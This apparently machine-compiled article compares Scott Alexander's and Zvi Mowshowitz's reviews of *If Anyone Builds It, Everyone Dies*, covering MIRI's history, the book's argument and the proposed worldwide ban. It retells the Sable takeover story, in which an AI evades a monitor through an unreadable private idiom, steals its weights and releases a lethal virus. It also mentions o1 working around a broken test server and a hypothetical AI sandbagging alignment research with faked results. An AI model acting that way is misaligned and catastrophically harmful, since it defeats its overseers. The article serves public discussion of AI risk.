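# Scott Alexander's and Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

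## The book, its authors and the two reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses human ability. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025. Both authors belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. They wrote the 256-page book for readers with no background in the field, and it reached the New York Times best-seller lists within weeks. Several newspapers recommended it warmly, but one reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual.

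Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, had blogged about AI risk for years before they reviewed the book in detail. Both told general readers to read it, though neither shared the authors' near-certainty. Unlike a newspaper critic new to the argument, they had long ago decided to take it seriously, so they could focus on which parts hold up.

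### What the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a machine mind that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They divide intelligence into two abilities, predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. Their thesis, which they mean literally, is that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

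The book's title leaves out the condition about techniques and understanding, so it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold that every possible superintelligence would be lethal. In a strategy statement of January 2024, their institute, MIRI (2024), wrote that never developing superintelligence would be "an enormous tragedy". Yudkowsky and Soares also set no date. They say they do not know whether the world has ten years left, and they consider the outcome much easier to predict than the timing. Their thesis is not about the chatbots of 2025, which they consider still shallow in some important way compared with a twelve-year-old child.

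Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers begin with an enormous set of random numbers, called weights, and a training process adjusts them until the system's output scores well. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour or can read it from the weights afterwards, so the authors describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Training favours systems that succeed, and systems that pursue goals tenaciously succeed more often, so they tend to acquire something like wants. It is much harder to control what those wants are. Natural selection similarly favoured human ancestors who had more surviving children, but produced a species that likes ice cream and uses contraception.

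Alignment is the task of making an AI system want and do what people want of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, however its makers train it. Such an AI would have other uses for the matter and energy that people depend on, and would be able to take them, even if it hated no one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers get only one real attempt at alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence will not let anyone fix it.

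The first of the book's three parts sets out this argument, with many parables and historical parallels. The second tells a story, set in the very near future, in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control, gathers resources and eventually causes human extinction. In the third part, the authors explain why they expect existing alignment plans to fail and call for an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI.

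### How MIRI came to write for the public

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into it, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to human survival.

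Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that they regard some effects of MIRI's early work with "ambivalence or regret", and they give two examples. At a conference it organised, MIRI introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of what became Google DeepMind, to their first major funder. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky interested many people in artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of a human mind) and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (a phrase Alton also quotes in *The end is nigh*). Mowshowitz writes in his review that the effort "backfired spectacularly".

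His explanation is that a warning about an overwhelmingly powerful technology also advertises it. Listeners conclude that anything so dangerous must be important and valuable, and then that they should build it before somebody worse does. In Transformer's *Book Review*, Shakeel Hashim similarly describes the warnings as intoxicating as well as alarming. It is hard to know how much difference MIRI made. Hassabis and Legg might have found money elsewhere, and Altman's remark is one founder's recollection of how a decision was made. Still, this history gave MIRI some reason to hesitate before warning a much larger audience.

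For most of the following decade MIRI worked mainly on research. In 2013 it began work on what it called Agent Foundations, a largely mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new set of projects that involved more engineering. Soares reported in December 2020 that this newer work had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up its views.

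The best-known document of that period is Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke and opened by stating that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Only the title and one answer near the end were joking. In the rest, Yudkowsky gave his honest view and advised people who shared it to keep improving the odds a little at a time, without depending emotionally on the odds ever becoming good.

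Many readers wrongly took the post to mean that MIRI had given up. Soares had already been pessimistic in 2014, when he put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 percent, though he grew more hopeful for a while afterwards. When a colleague surveyed MIRI's staff about a year before the post, only five replied, and their estimates of the chance of disaster varied from 66 to 98 percent.

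The public response to AI in 2023 changed the organisation's direction. Some of MIRI's staff were more impressed by OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be, and grew more pessimistic about how much time was left. But people outside the field were willing to listen. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive that autumn, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

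In the January 2024 statement, Bourgon announced that MIRI would now pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its reasoning to a broad audience to support that aim, and continue research at a lower priority than before. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote, where Thiergart thought research remained MIRI's real advantage in the longer run and expected more from technical arguments addressed to government advisers and AI companies than from philosophical ones addressed to the public. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy change as the organisation's "new top priority".

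In May, MIRI published a second statement, written by Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, on how to go about this. MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, arguing that plenty of other organisations already did that and that such drastic measures would never pass unless policymakers understood the whole case.

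The same statement listed what the team hoped to produce, including "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for the complications such a book would have to leave out. The book is now out, and its authors publish supplementary material online for each chapter. Duleba also wrote that MIRI did not want to build up Yudkowsky's personal fame and would prefer to find another public face. Yudkowsky's name is nevertheless first on the cover, although Soares co-wrote the book.

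The new policy took a while to show results. *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, by Howe, describes a team that started the year with two people and hired three more by the end of April. Staff agreed about the danger but disagreed about how to persuade ordinary people of it, which surprised some newcomers. The senior staff knew from long experience the mistakes clever readers make with MIRI's arguments, while the new writers were used to teaching a more mainstream audience, and each group doubted the other's methods. The team missed its planned launch dates for a new website. Howe also mentions at least one large project from 2024 that MIRI was not yet ready to discuss, probably the book.

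MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had dropped plans for its first fundraiser since 2019 because it had just over two years of reserves. It did ask for donations a year later, after the book came out. In the discussion of that appeal, MIRI (2025) cited the book and its publicity as evidence that it could succeed at work it had never tried before.

### The reviewers and their reviews

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has continued it since January 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. It covers medicine, philosophy, politics and other subjects, and regularly features long book reviews. The blog is a central gathering point for the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning that grew partly around Yudkowsky's writing. The blog's readers hold regular meetups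 in about two hundred cities. Altman has also praised it, so Alexander has readers on both sides of the argument about whether to build superintelligence.

Alexander had recently helped to write an AI scenario himself when he read the book's Sable story. Earlier in 2025 he, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several others had published *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI might develop over the following two years. He had also assessed MIRI as a possible recipient of grants in 2024, and he opens his review with that episode (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Book Review*, 2025). When he asked why he should fund MIRI rather than better-connected groups, one of which had just recruited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as its spokesman, MIRI answered "moral clarity".

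Alexander uses the story to describe a division within AI safety. He places himself with the majority, the incrementalists, who are unsure how large the danger is and favour gradual measures: keeping AI companies honest and transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay competitive, and studying how AI systems come to have goals. He says MIRI sees these measures as like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. He is therefore reviewing a book whose authors think his own approach is hopeless.

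Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, is more specialised. It once covered other subjects, but he shifted its focus to AI. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was written by a former reader who stopped reading the newsletter when its focus changed. Its main feature is a numbered series of long digests of AI news and commentary, which had reached number 47 by January 2024. Mowshowitz knows the book's arguments thoroughly and warns his regular subscribers that they will already have seen most of them.

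This familiarity is a drawback because both men recommend the book to people quite unlike themselves. Mowshowitz admits that he finds it difficult to judge how it will strike a newcomer because he is outside its target audience. The semi-outsider just mentioned, who had given AI risk little thought before picking up the book in response to Alexander's review, offers a small piece of evidence. But this is only one person, who already read Astral Codex Ten.

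Alexander's review appeared about 11 September 2025, while the book was still on preorder, and the podcast reading of it followed on the 12th. That same day, Mowshowitz accidentally emailed his review to subscribers. He took it down and published it as planned on 19 September. In the meantime, he collected other people's responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* [sic]. They included the economics commentator Matthew Yglesias, who recommended the book but doubted that superintelligence was imminent, and the economist Robin Hanson, who rejected its reasoning. A second collection, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came later.

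Alexander's review is an essay in numbered sections that starts with MIRI and its place in the field. Mowshowitz goes through the book in order, quoting it at length and adding his comments, in such detail that he advises people to read the book first. He had read Alexander's review, thought it very good, and answers parts of it in his own.

Alexander recommends the book to general readers, even though he is much less certain of its main premise than its authors are. Mowshowitz calls it the best treatment of the problem for non-experts that he has seen, and accepts its thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". Clara Collier mentions both recommendations in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* and thinks they are too forgiving. Collier writes that people who worry about AI are naturally tempted to welcome anything that draws attention to the risk, but argues that "details matter".

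## How far the reviewers accepted the argument and the Sable story

Mowshowitz accepts nearly every step of the book's argument and disagrees only with its level of certainty. Alexander takes the argument seriously but puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent. They disagree more openly about the Sable story, which Alexander thinks weakens the book but Mowshowitz defends.

### The argument step by step

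The book defines intelligence as two abilities, predicting and steering. A mind can be very good at both and still steer towards anything. Skilfully driving to a supermarket, for example, is still a failure if the driver needed a hospital. Making an AI more intelligent therefore does not by itself give it better goals, which Mowshowitz calls "orthogonality", the usual term in the field. The book also argues that physics allows machines to surpass brains, and that an AI able to build a smarter AI could set off a rapid series of improvements.

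Some readers doubt that intelligence confers so much power. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers them with a parable, which Alexander's review quotes at length. Several gods compete, each sponsoring a kind of living thing, and the god of the apes relies on their intelligence. The redwood-god objects that an ape can't think its way into orbit because its metabolism can't produce rocket fuel.

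Mowshowitz's one reservation here is that he thinks most people, and most AIs, predict much more than they steer, following habits and letting events take their course. He cites the blogger Sarah Constantin, who argued in 2019 that humans who are not concentrating are not general intelligences. He thinks a mind with limited computing power is right to steer so little, but that a sufficiently advanced mind without such limits would always steer. His reservation therefore doesn't affect the conclusion about superintelligence. It may matter more for the weaker systems that come first, because an AI that runs mostly on habit is less likely to plot.

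Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that nobody can read an AI's goals from its weights. They compare this to predicting a person's character from DNA. The information is there, but nobody knows how to extract more than simple facts such as eye colour. Mowshowitz agrees. He says progress in reading AI systems' internal workings is real but small, and complains that some people have told Congress the problem is already solved.

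Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces something like wants. They use "want" to describe behaviour, without any claim about feelings, so the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Their example from a language model is o1. In a hacking exercise set by OpenAI, o1 had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server that, by accident, was not running. The model found a way to start the server so that it would return the text directly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this tenacity as a property of winning moves, which any process that selects for winning will tend to find. Mowshowitz adds that training on one kind of task should strengthen the tendency on others.

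But an AI's wants need not match its training target. Mowshowitz divides this problem in two. First, developers train for a measurable approximation of what they want. Second, the training produces drives that add up to that approximation only under training conditions. The drives remain when conditions change, which is how *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains human birth control. Alexander gives other examples of what evolution produced from its single target, such as people who hope to discover quantum gravity and people who take vows of celibacy.

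The authors illustrate the step with Mink, an invented chatbot that its makers train to keep users engaged. They describe what it might do as a superintelligence in four versions:

- With no complications, Mink cages people and makes them chat all day while expressing delight.
- With a minor complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills everyone and builds those instead.
- With a modest one, certain meaningless strings of text set off its sense of engagement better than any conversation, and it spends eternity receiving them.
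- With a big one, it turns out to prefer angry partners to happy ones.

Alexander says that the last version is no stranger than a peacock's tail, and that no sensible forecast of how far goals might drift would have predicted what evolution produced in humans. While its makers could still correct it, Mink would tell them it wanted good chats with people. It might even believe this, just as someone who has never heard of opioids would sincerely deny wanting heroin.

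Alexander thinks the authors handle this step remarkably well, though he wonders whether it is the one most people doubt. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), Buck Shlegeris (2025) also praises their treatment of evolution, but objects that they leave out several ways AI training differs from it. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and used to work with both authors.

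One possible difference between evolution and AI training comes up in Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), a later post of forecasts. Language models already seem to understand human values in detail, and so far they seem surprisingly friendly. In some experiments, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it behave badly in many others. Alexander infers that "good by human standards" may be a single direction inside a model, so that changing part of it changes the rest. Evolution had nothing like this to build on. The friendliness alone is weak evidence, since Mink would seem friendly too, but the experiments bear more directly on how a model's goals are connected.

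Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for a superintelligence with alien goals to keep people around. In Mowshowitz's summary of their case, it could build better workers than humans, would gain more from using humans' atoms than from trading with them, and could design more satisfying pets. It would also have a reason not to leave humans alone, since they might start a nuclear war or build a rival. Raemon (2025), a writer on the rationalist forum LessWrong who thinks the book's title is probably true, recalls the pair's reply about pets in *The title is reasonable*. They replied that people keep dogs and not wolves, so anyone hoping to be kept as a pet should imagine an equivalent change in humans.

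People who accept the earlier steps disagree about this one. In Asterisk, Collier notes that most AI safety advocates expect a superintelligence to be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree about whether extinction would follow. Shlegeris thinks an AI barely strong enough to win might have to kill people to do so, while a far stronger one could take over with fewer deaths. Raemon answers that sparing humanity would mean a large loss for the AI, because any delay in using the Earth's resources would leave it with whole galaxies fewer later, and puts the chance that an AI's slight kindness would prevent an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent.

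The last step of the argument is that humanity gets only one try. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a first superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Engineers can experiment on weaker systems first, but these are a poor guide to a system that could defeat humanity. The book adds that even a clever scheme for getting two tries would have to work the first time. Mowshowitz thinks this is what sets the problem apart. He is mostly relaxed about deepfakes and job losses, because people can respond to those after they happen.

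### How sure the reviewers are

Mowshowitz gives no number for his "probably", but still concludes from it that building superintelligence under anything like present conditions would be very unwise.

In the opening of his review, Alexander gives 5, 15 or 30 percent as the kind of risk that incrementalists have in mind. He finds MIRI cagey about its own figure and guesses it is 95 to 99 percent. Later he puts his own estimate under 25 percent and calls himself a boring moderate.

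The 2026 post is more exact. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so, assuming companies keep up their present safety efforts. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50 percent. If those AIs spare humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. His combined estimate of disaster in this broad sense is therefore about 44 percent (20 percent, plus 30 percent of the remaining 80), which is much less moderate than 20 percent. He admits he may be optimistic about safety techniques because he does not understand them well enough to see their flaws.

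Many people won't consider the argument at all because they have heard too many forecasts of catastrophe. Alexander takes this position seriously. He compares warnings about AI with those about collapsing fertility, falling sperm counts and dying bees, each of which has a large literature that few people will read. Advocates can always say that even a 5 or 10 percent risk justifies changing everything. Most people shrug and wait for firmer evidence, and when asked why, they often give a bad reason, such as that nobody may assert anything without mathematical proof.

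Alexander thinks shrugging off such warnings has served people well on the whole. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and a stronger response would have been far worse. But the same habit failed in early 2020, when the media called worries about COVID speculative even though the virus had already escaped every plausible attempt at containment. He concludes that no single rule separates the two cases and that people need practical wisdom, such as knowing to call an ambulance for bleeding eyes but not for a sore toe.

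By that standard Alexander finds AI more worrying than sperm counts, and he thinks people need to act in advance against a danger that can outwit them. This repeats the one-try step and is a better reason than the appeal to wisdom, because waiting for evidence only works if people can still act on it. He then applies the suspicion to himself, noting that a sceptic could say he took up AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and dismisses newer causes because he already has one.

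The difference between "probably" and "certainly" matters for policy because it reflects different beliefs about what gradual measures can achieve. If Alexander is right that present safety efforts reduce the risk from 50 percent to 20, continuing to expand them would help a great deal. Anyone who puts the risk above 95 percent despite those efforts must think they accomplish almost nothing, so only a worldwide halt looks adequate. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in the discussion under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and favours combining many measures that each help a little, including efforts to slow AI development.

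A lower estimate of the risk does not automatically favour the gradual approach, though. MacAskill's opponent in that exchange argued that even a double-digit chance of ruin should rule out a race to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that someone could consistently put the risk at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew nobody who did. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by contrast, Mowshowitz responded to a critic who was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but still considered the danger unacceptably high. He wrote that with those beliefs he would favour not building superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to manage that.

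### What could change before superintelligence

Shlegeris has a good deal of sympathy for the thesis that superintelligence built with present techniques would kill everyone. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often slide into the unqualified version in the title, which needs the further premise that either superintelligence will arrive in a world much like the present one or the changes before then will make no difference. Since they decline to predict when it will arrive, they must rely on the changes making no difference, which Shlegeris says they barely discuss.

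He rejects that premise himself. He expects powerful AI to be in use for a while before anyone can build a superintelligence, which would give researchers much more practice with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. He sees opportunities to reduce the risk at each stage along the way, and he would put most of the effort into those. He also thinks the book focuses too much on minds of unlimited intelligence, and he finds its prediction that an AI would conspire against its makers less convincing for an AI that is barely superhuman.

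Raemon answers that someone who expects our understanding of AI to improve isn't disagreeing with the thesis, because the thesis is about building superintelligence with roughly today's understanding. This is a correct reading of the book's sentence, but it also concedes much of what Shlegeris wants, because the thesis then doesn't address how likely it is that our understanding will still be near its present level when superintelligence is built.

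The more substantial replies are about whether the intervening years would help. Commenters on Shlegeris's review pointed out that a period of useful, profitable AI also builds economic momentum, which makes it harder to stop later. One commenter, using the book's comparison of alignment research to alchemy, wrote that on Shlegeris's view AI assistance would take the field from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. The commenter thought this should worry anyone hearing the plan for the first time.

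Alexander's later position, set out in *My AI Opinions*, is close to Shlegeris's. He argues that the least intelligent AI that could solve alignment might be no cleverer than the best human researchers, since companies could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries. If it arrives before any AI that could take over, it can solve alignment for us. The obvious danger is that a misaligned AI would deliberately fail while pretending to try. Alexander replies that such an AI would still need to solve alignment to make its successors share its own goals, so it would have to do good research in secret while giving people faked results. He thinks people would have a fair chance of catching this.

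Alexander also gives even odds of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. MIRI does not count on one clear enough to be worth waiting for. Alexander thinks a warning shot is plausible because present systems fail in bizarre and uncoordinated ways that people can notice. However, he also gives reasons to doubt it, since companies may dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs and a truly capable scheming AI would wait.

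### The Sable story

The middle part of the book tells a story meant to make the argument concrete. Alton's summary calls the company in it Galvanic, while Alexander calls it DeepAI. The company's new model, Sable, gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and the engineers use every chip they have to run it on hard mathematics problems for 16 hours. They forbid it to think about improving itself and assign a smaller AI to watch for this. Under that pressure, Sable's reasoning drifts into a new idiom that the monitor does not recognise, and Sable uses it to reason its way to a decision to escape.

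In Alexander's account, the company plans to release only a weaker version, but Sable arranges for its own training to pass the plan on to that version. The released copies find one another, steal the model's weights and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. Sable does not kill everyone immediately, because it still needs people to keep the power on. It also delays making itself superintelligent, because it has its own alignment problem and cannot be sure a successor would share its goals.

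Sable releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and a month later causes, on average, twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI replace the workers they have lost. Sable then solves its own alignment problem, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people. It kills them directly or as a side effect, for instance when waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

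Alexander's main objection is to parallel scaling, which he calls a deus ex machina. Incrementalists expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over years, while MIRI expects one AI to become dangerous suddenly, as happens in the story through parallel scaling. Alexander argues that Yudkowsky and Soares should defend this scenario at length if they think it likely, because it is their central disagreement with everyone else, and that otherwise they have rigged the story. He has argued with them about sudden jumps before and still does not understand why they expect one.

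Alexander also finds the plot needlessly dramatic. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped write, an AI gradually becomes misaligned during testing, its makers release it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it the economy because doing so is profitable. Every twist in Sable's story gives readers another chance to stop believing it. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who said nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, an objection he now considers laughable.

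Mowshowitz agrees that people will probably hand over control to AI with few safeguards, and mentions that Albania has already appointed an AI minister. But he thinks many newcomers would refuse to believe this, so the book had to show an AI winning without such help. He says the outcome doesn't depend on most of the story's details. At many points Sable tries several things and it doesn't matter which one works, and the story often assumes that an easy route fails.

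He identifies three "hard steps" that the story depends on. All the copies of Sable must work together towards one end, Sable must gain a large lead over other AIs, and people must fail to recognise what is happening in time to organise a response. He is least troubled by the third step, because he expects that plenty of people would suspect something and little would change, as when manufacturers kept adding lead to petrol for decades despite clear warning signs. He also notes that Sable's private language may matter to the plot, since AI systems have so far mostly reasoned in human language, which their makers can read.

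Mowshowitz replies that signs of parallel scaling appeared after Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story, and names Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which pursues several lines of reasoning at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". Running thousands of agents at once on one hard problem can therefore work, though the result is not evidence about what goals such an AI would have.

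Deep Think answers Alexander's doubt that the technique existed, but not his complaint that it gave one AI a sudden lead. A technique that several companies are developing step by step would not necessarily give any one AI such a lead.

Raemon defends the story on both counts, arguing that any account of a superintelligence will sound like science fiction and that the authors avoided technologies with no existing examples. Raemon also thinks Sable improves about as fast as current trends would predict. A moderate who expects something less strange would have to believe that long-running exponential trends are about to stop for unclear reasons. Raemon thinks *AI 2027* describes an earlier kind of failure, in which people give power away freely, and that it would sound just as outlandish if the details were filled in.

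Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, disagreed in a reply to Raemon. He wrote that the moderates already expect AI to advance very rapidly, so the point about exponential trends does not count against their view. He placed *AI 2027* in roughly the most abrupt 35 percent of the futures he considers possible, and the Sable story in the most abrupt 15 percent. In the story, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, while its makers are still impressed by modest theorems. No other AI does anything important, and the world seems hardly to have changed, although systems nearly as capable should already exist. Greenblatt would expect a company to find a poor version of parallel scaling first and spend time tuning it. He acknowledged that the book's choices made the story simpler to write, and that a more gradual path could still end badly,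 though he thought it would be substantially safer.

Shlegeris also expects engineers to add chips in stages, if only for practical reasons, but doubts that this would save a careless company. A commenter on his review explained how it might fail. If the company went from 20,000 chips to 200,000 and the model started to misbehave at 40,000, the engineers would skip the range in which it misbehaves but cannot yet hide it. They could double the number each time instead, but the commenter asked how anyone would know that doubling was cautious enough.

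## What the reviewers made of the proposed worldwide ban

Neither Mowshowitz nor Alexander called for the ban in his review. Mowshowitz wants governments to prepare for one in case they need it, while Alexander supports gradual measures and leaves the larger decision for later.

### The terms of the ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to outlaw further development of frontier AI. They say the ban must be worldwide because a superintelligence built in one country would kill people in all of them. For the same reason, they don't think it would be safe for even the most responsible company or country to build one first.

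Their plan would move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI to places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. Nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, so they suggest a low limit, equal to eight of the most advanced 2024 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI). Owning nine without international monitoring would be illegal. Collier notes in Asterisk that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs.

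They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. The chip limit depends on this ban, since better techniques let people build more capable AI with the same chips.

To explain enforcement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia have agreed to stop, but another nuclear power starts building a data centre to advance AI. The treaty powers would tell that country that the project frightens them, ask it to stop, and offer it membership on equal terms. If it refused, they would destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk because they think data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

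Alton thinks this plan would have a huge chance of starting a nuclear war. He also mocks the idea that the superpowers would trust one another, or that China would accept an American attack on North Korea. The objection about trust is weak, since the plan has rival powers inspect the chips to deal with their distrust. The danger of escalation is real, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept it openly. Someone nearly certain that the data centre would lead to human extinction can justify that risk. The risk is much harder to justify at the odds Alexander gives, especially if the data centre is only one step on the way to superintelligence.

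### Mowshowitz's position

Mowshowitz thinks that people who see no way to survive without a ban are right to say so and to accept what follows from that belief, but he isn't convinced that a ban is the only way. He agrees that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence under present conditions, and he would prefer that everyone hold off until they are in a much better position. He points out that this view doesn't commit him to any particular measure. He thinks a unilateral pause would not help at present, and he grants that building it first might be the least bad option for someone who truly cannot stop the others.

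He fully supports preparing for a treaty. He wants governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce one, and the transparency and expertise needed to judge whether and when to use that ability. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise urge politicians they have failed to persuade to at least make it possible to "slam on the brakes later".

Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend this as a first choice, however. In a note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book, they advise governments against smaller steps that only preserve the option of a halt, because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

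Mowshowitz's beliefs give some support to that advice. He expects people to dismiss alarms, and he warns that nobody will know when society has become too dependent on AI to turn back. If he is right, governments could build everything a treaty needs and never decide that the time has come to use it. Preparing would still be worthwhile, since countries can't improvise an inspection system in a crisis, but they would have to decide in advance what evidence would make them act.

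The book does not discuss whether monitoring is technically possible, but Mowshowitz believes the participating countries could monitor whatever hardware they chose. He doesn't know how they would deal in the long run with GPUs in home computers or training spread over many small sites, though he bets that a world making this much effort would find an answer. The limit of eight GPUs struck him as insane at first, but he treats the exact number as negotiable. He also thinks China has been remarkably open to an agreement and that the United States is the bigger obstacle.

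Mowshowitz's most disputed claim is that the ban would restrict practical freedom less than Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires many online services to check their users' ages. He says the British authorities want people to show identification before they can change the settings on a home GPU or use Wikipedia. One reader objected that he gave no source. The reader had asked ChatGPT, and the answer was that the law does not require this, although parts of it were ambiguous enough to worry people. The Act does not require anyone to show identification to read Wikipedia.

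Part of the comparison still holds, since age checks affect millions of people in their daily lives, while very few people own more than eight top-end GPUs. The ban would be far harsher for AI researchers, because it would make it a crime to publish much of their ordinary work. It would probably also grow stricter over time. If techniques kept improving despite the ban on publication, smaller collections of chips would become dangerous, and inspectors would have to extend their monitoring towards home computers, a problem Mowshowitz has no answer for.

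### Alexander and the incrementalist programme

Alexander describes the ban as "more-or-less lifted from the playbook for dealing with nuclear weapons". In what appears to be his reply to a sceptical reader under the review, he said the reader's reasoning would rule out all arms control treaties, though many exist. He added that if some minor dictator tried to collect GPUs, other countries could choose whether to bomb him.

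He also dismissed the idea that America is in a race with China. He wrote that China was about a year behind, was refusing even to import the chips that could help it catch up, and planned to copy American advances. Another reader thought this went too far and pointed to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, arguing that the race is real and important.

The nuclear comparison shows that the ban is a familiar kind of policy, but it gives less reason to expect that the ban would work. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and in 2025 there were nine. That is a respectable result for nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every case, because the book argues that a single one would kill everyone.

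The main nuclear treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while an AI treaty would require the leading powers to give up something they badly want. Nuclear weapons make hardly anyone rich, so few companies lobby for the right to build them. To rule out secret training, a Chinese inspector would need access to American data centres full of military and commercial secrets.

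There are also reasons for more optimism. A government that fears superintelligence has its own reason to comply, and every government would prefer its rivals to comply. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, though a single rack of servers is not. Even a treaty that eventually failed would buy time.

Alexander's own programme would require much less of governments. He explains in the opening of his review (Astral Codex Ten Podcast) that incrementalists intend their gradual measures as a foundation. They expect to understand the threat better and have more public support once the really dangerous systems are close, and they would decide then what to do next.

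MIRI compares any achievable gains in company conduct, regulation and research to a hard hat against an asteroid, because it thinks they are too weak by orders of magnitude. It would stop all AI capabilities work now and restart only in some distant future, when the prospects look better.

Incrementalism works only if the danger becomes visible while people can still stop it and governments react in time. MIRI doesn't expect a clear enough warning, so its proposal depends on governments adopting an extraordinarily strict treaty without a disaster to prompt them, which history gives little reason to expect.

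Alexander's 2026 forecasts cast doubt on his own side's assumption. He gives only even odds of a warning shot before the point of no return, so on his figures there is a 50% chance that the plan to decide later will have to work without a warning shot. The forecasts also explain why he has not adopted the book's position. He credits present safety efforts with cutting the risk by more than half, and he hopes that AI systems about as clever as the best human researchers will solve alignment. An immediate halt would prevent companies from building those systems.

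That reasoning fits better with a different agreement, which some safety researchers call Plan A. Under it, the leading countries would use a strong treaty to slow AI development and continue it gradually, with far more safety work at each stage. Plan A's supporters complain that MIRI's proposal has no exit plan, and they worry about a thirty-year pause followed by a sudden rush. One answer is that countries able to stop for thirty years could also restart slowly. This is fair as long as the same cautious governments are in charge when the pause ends.

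### MIRI's draft agreement

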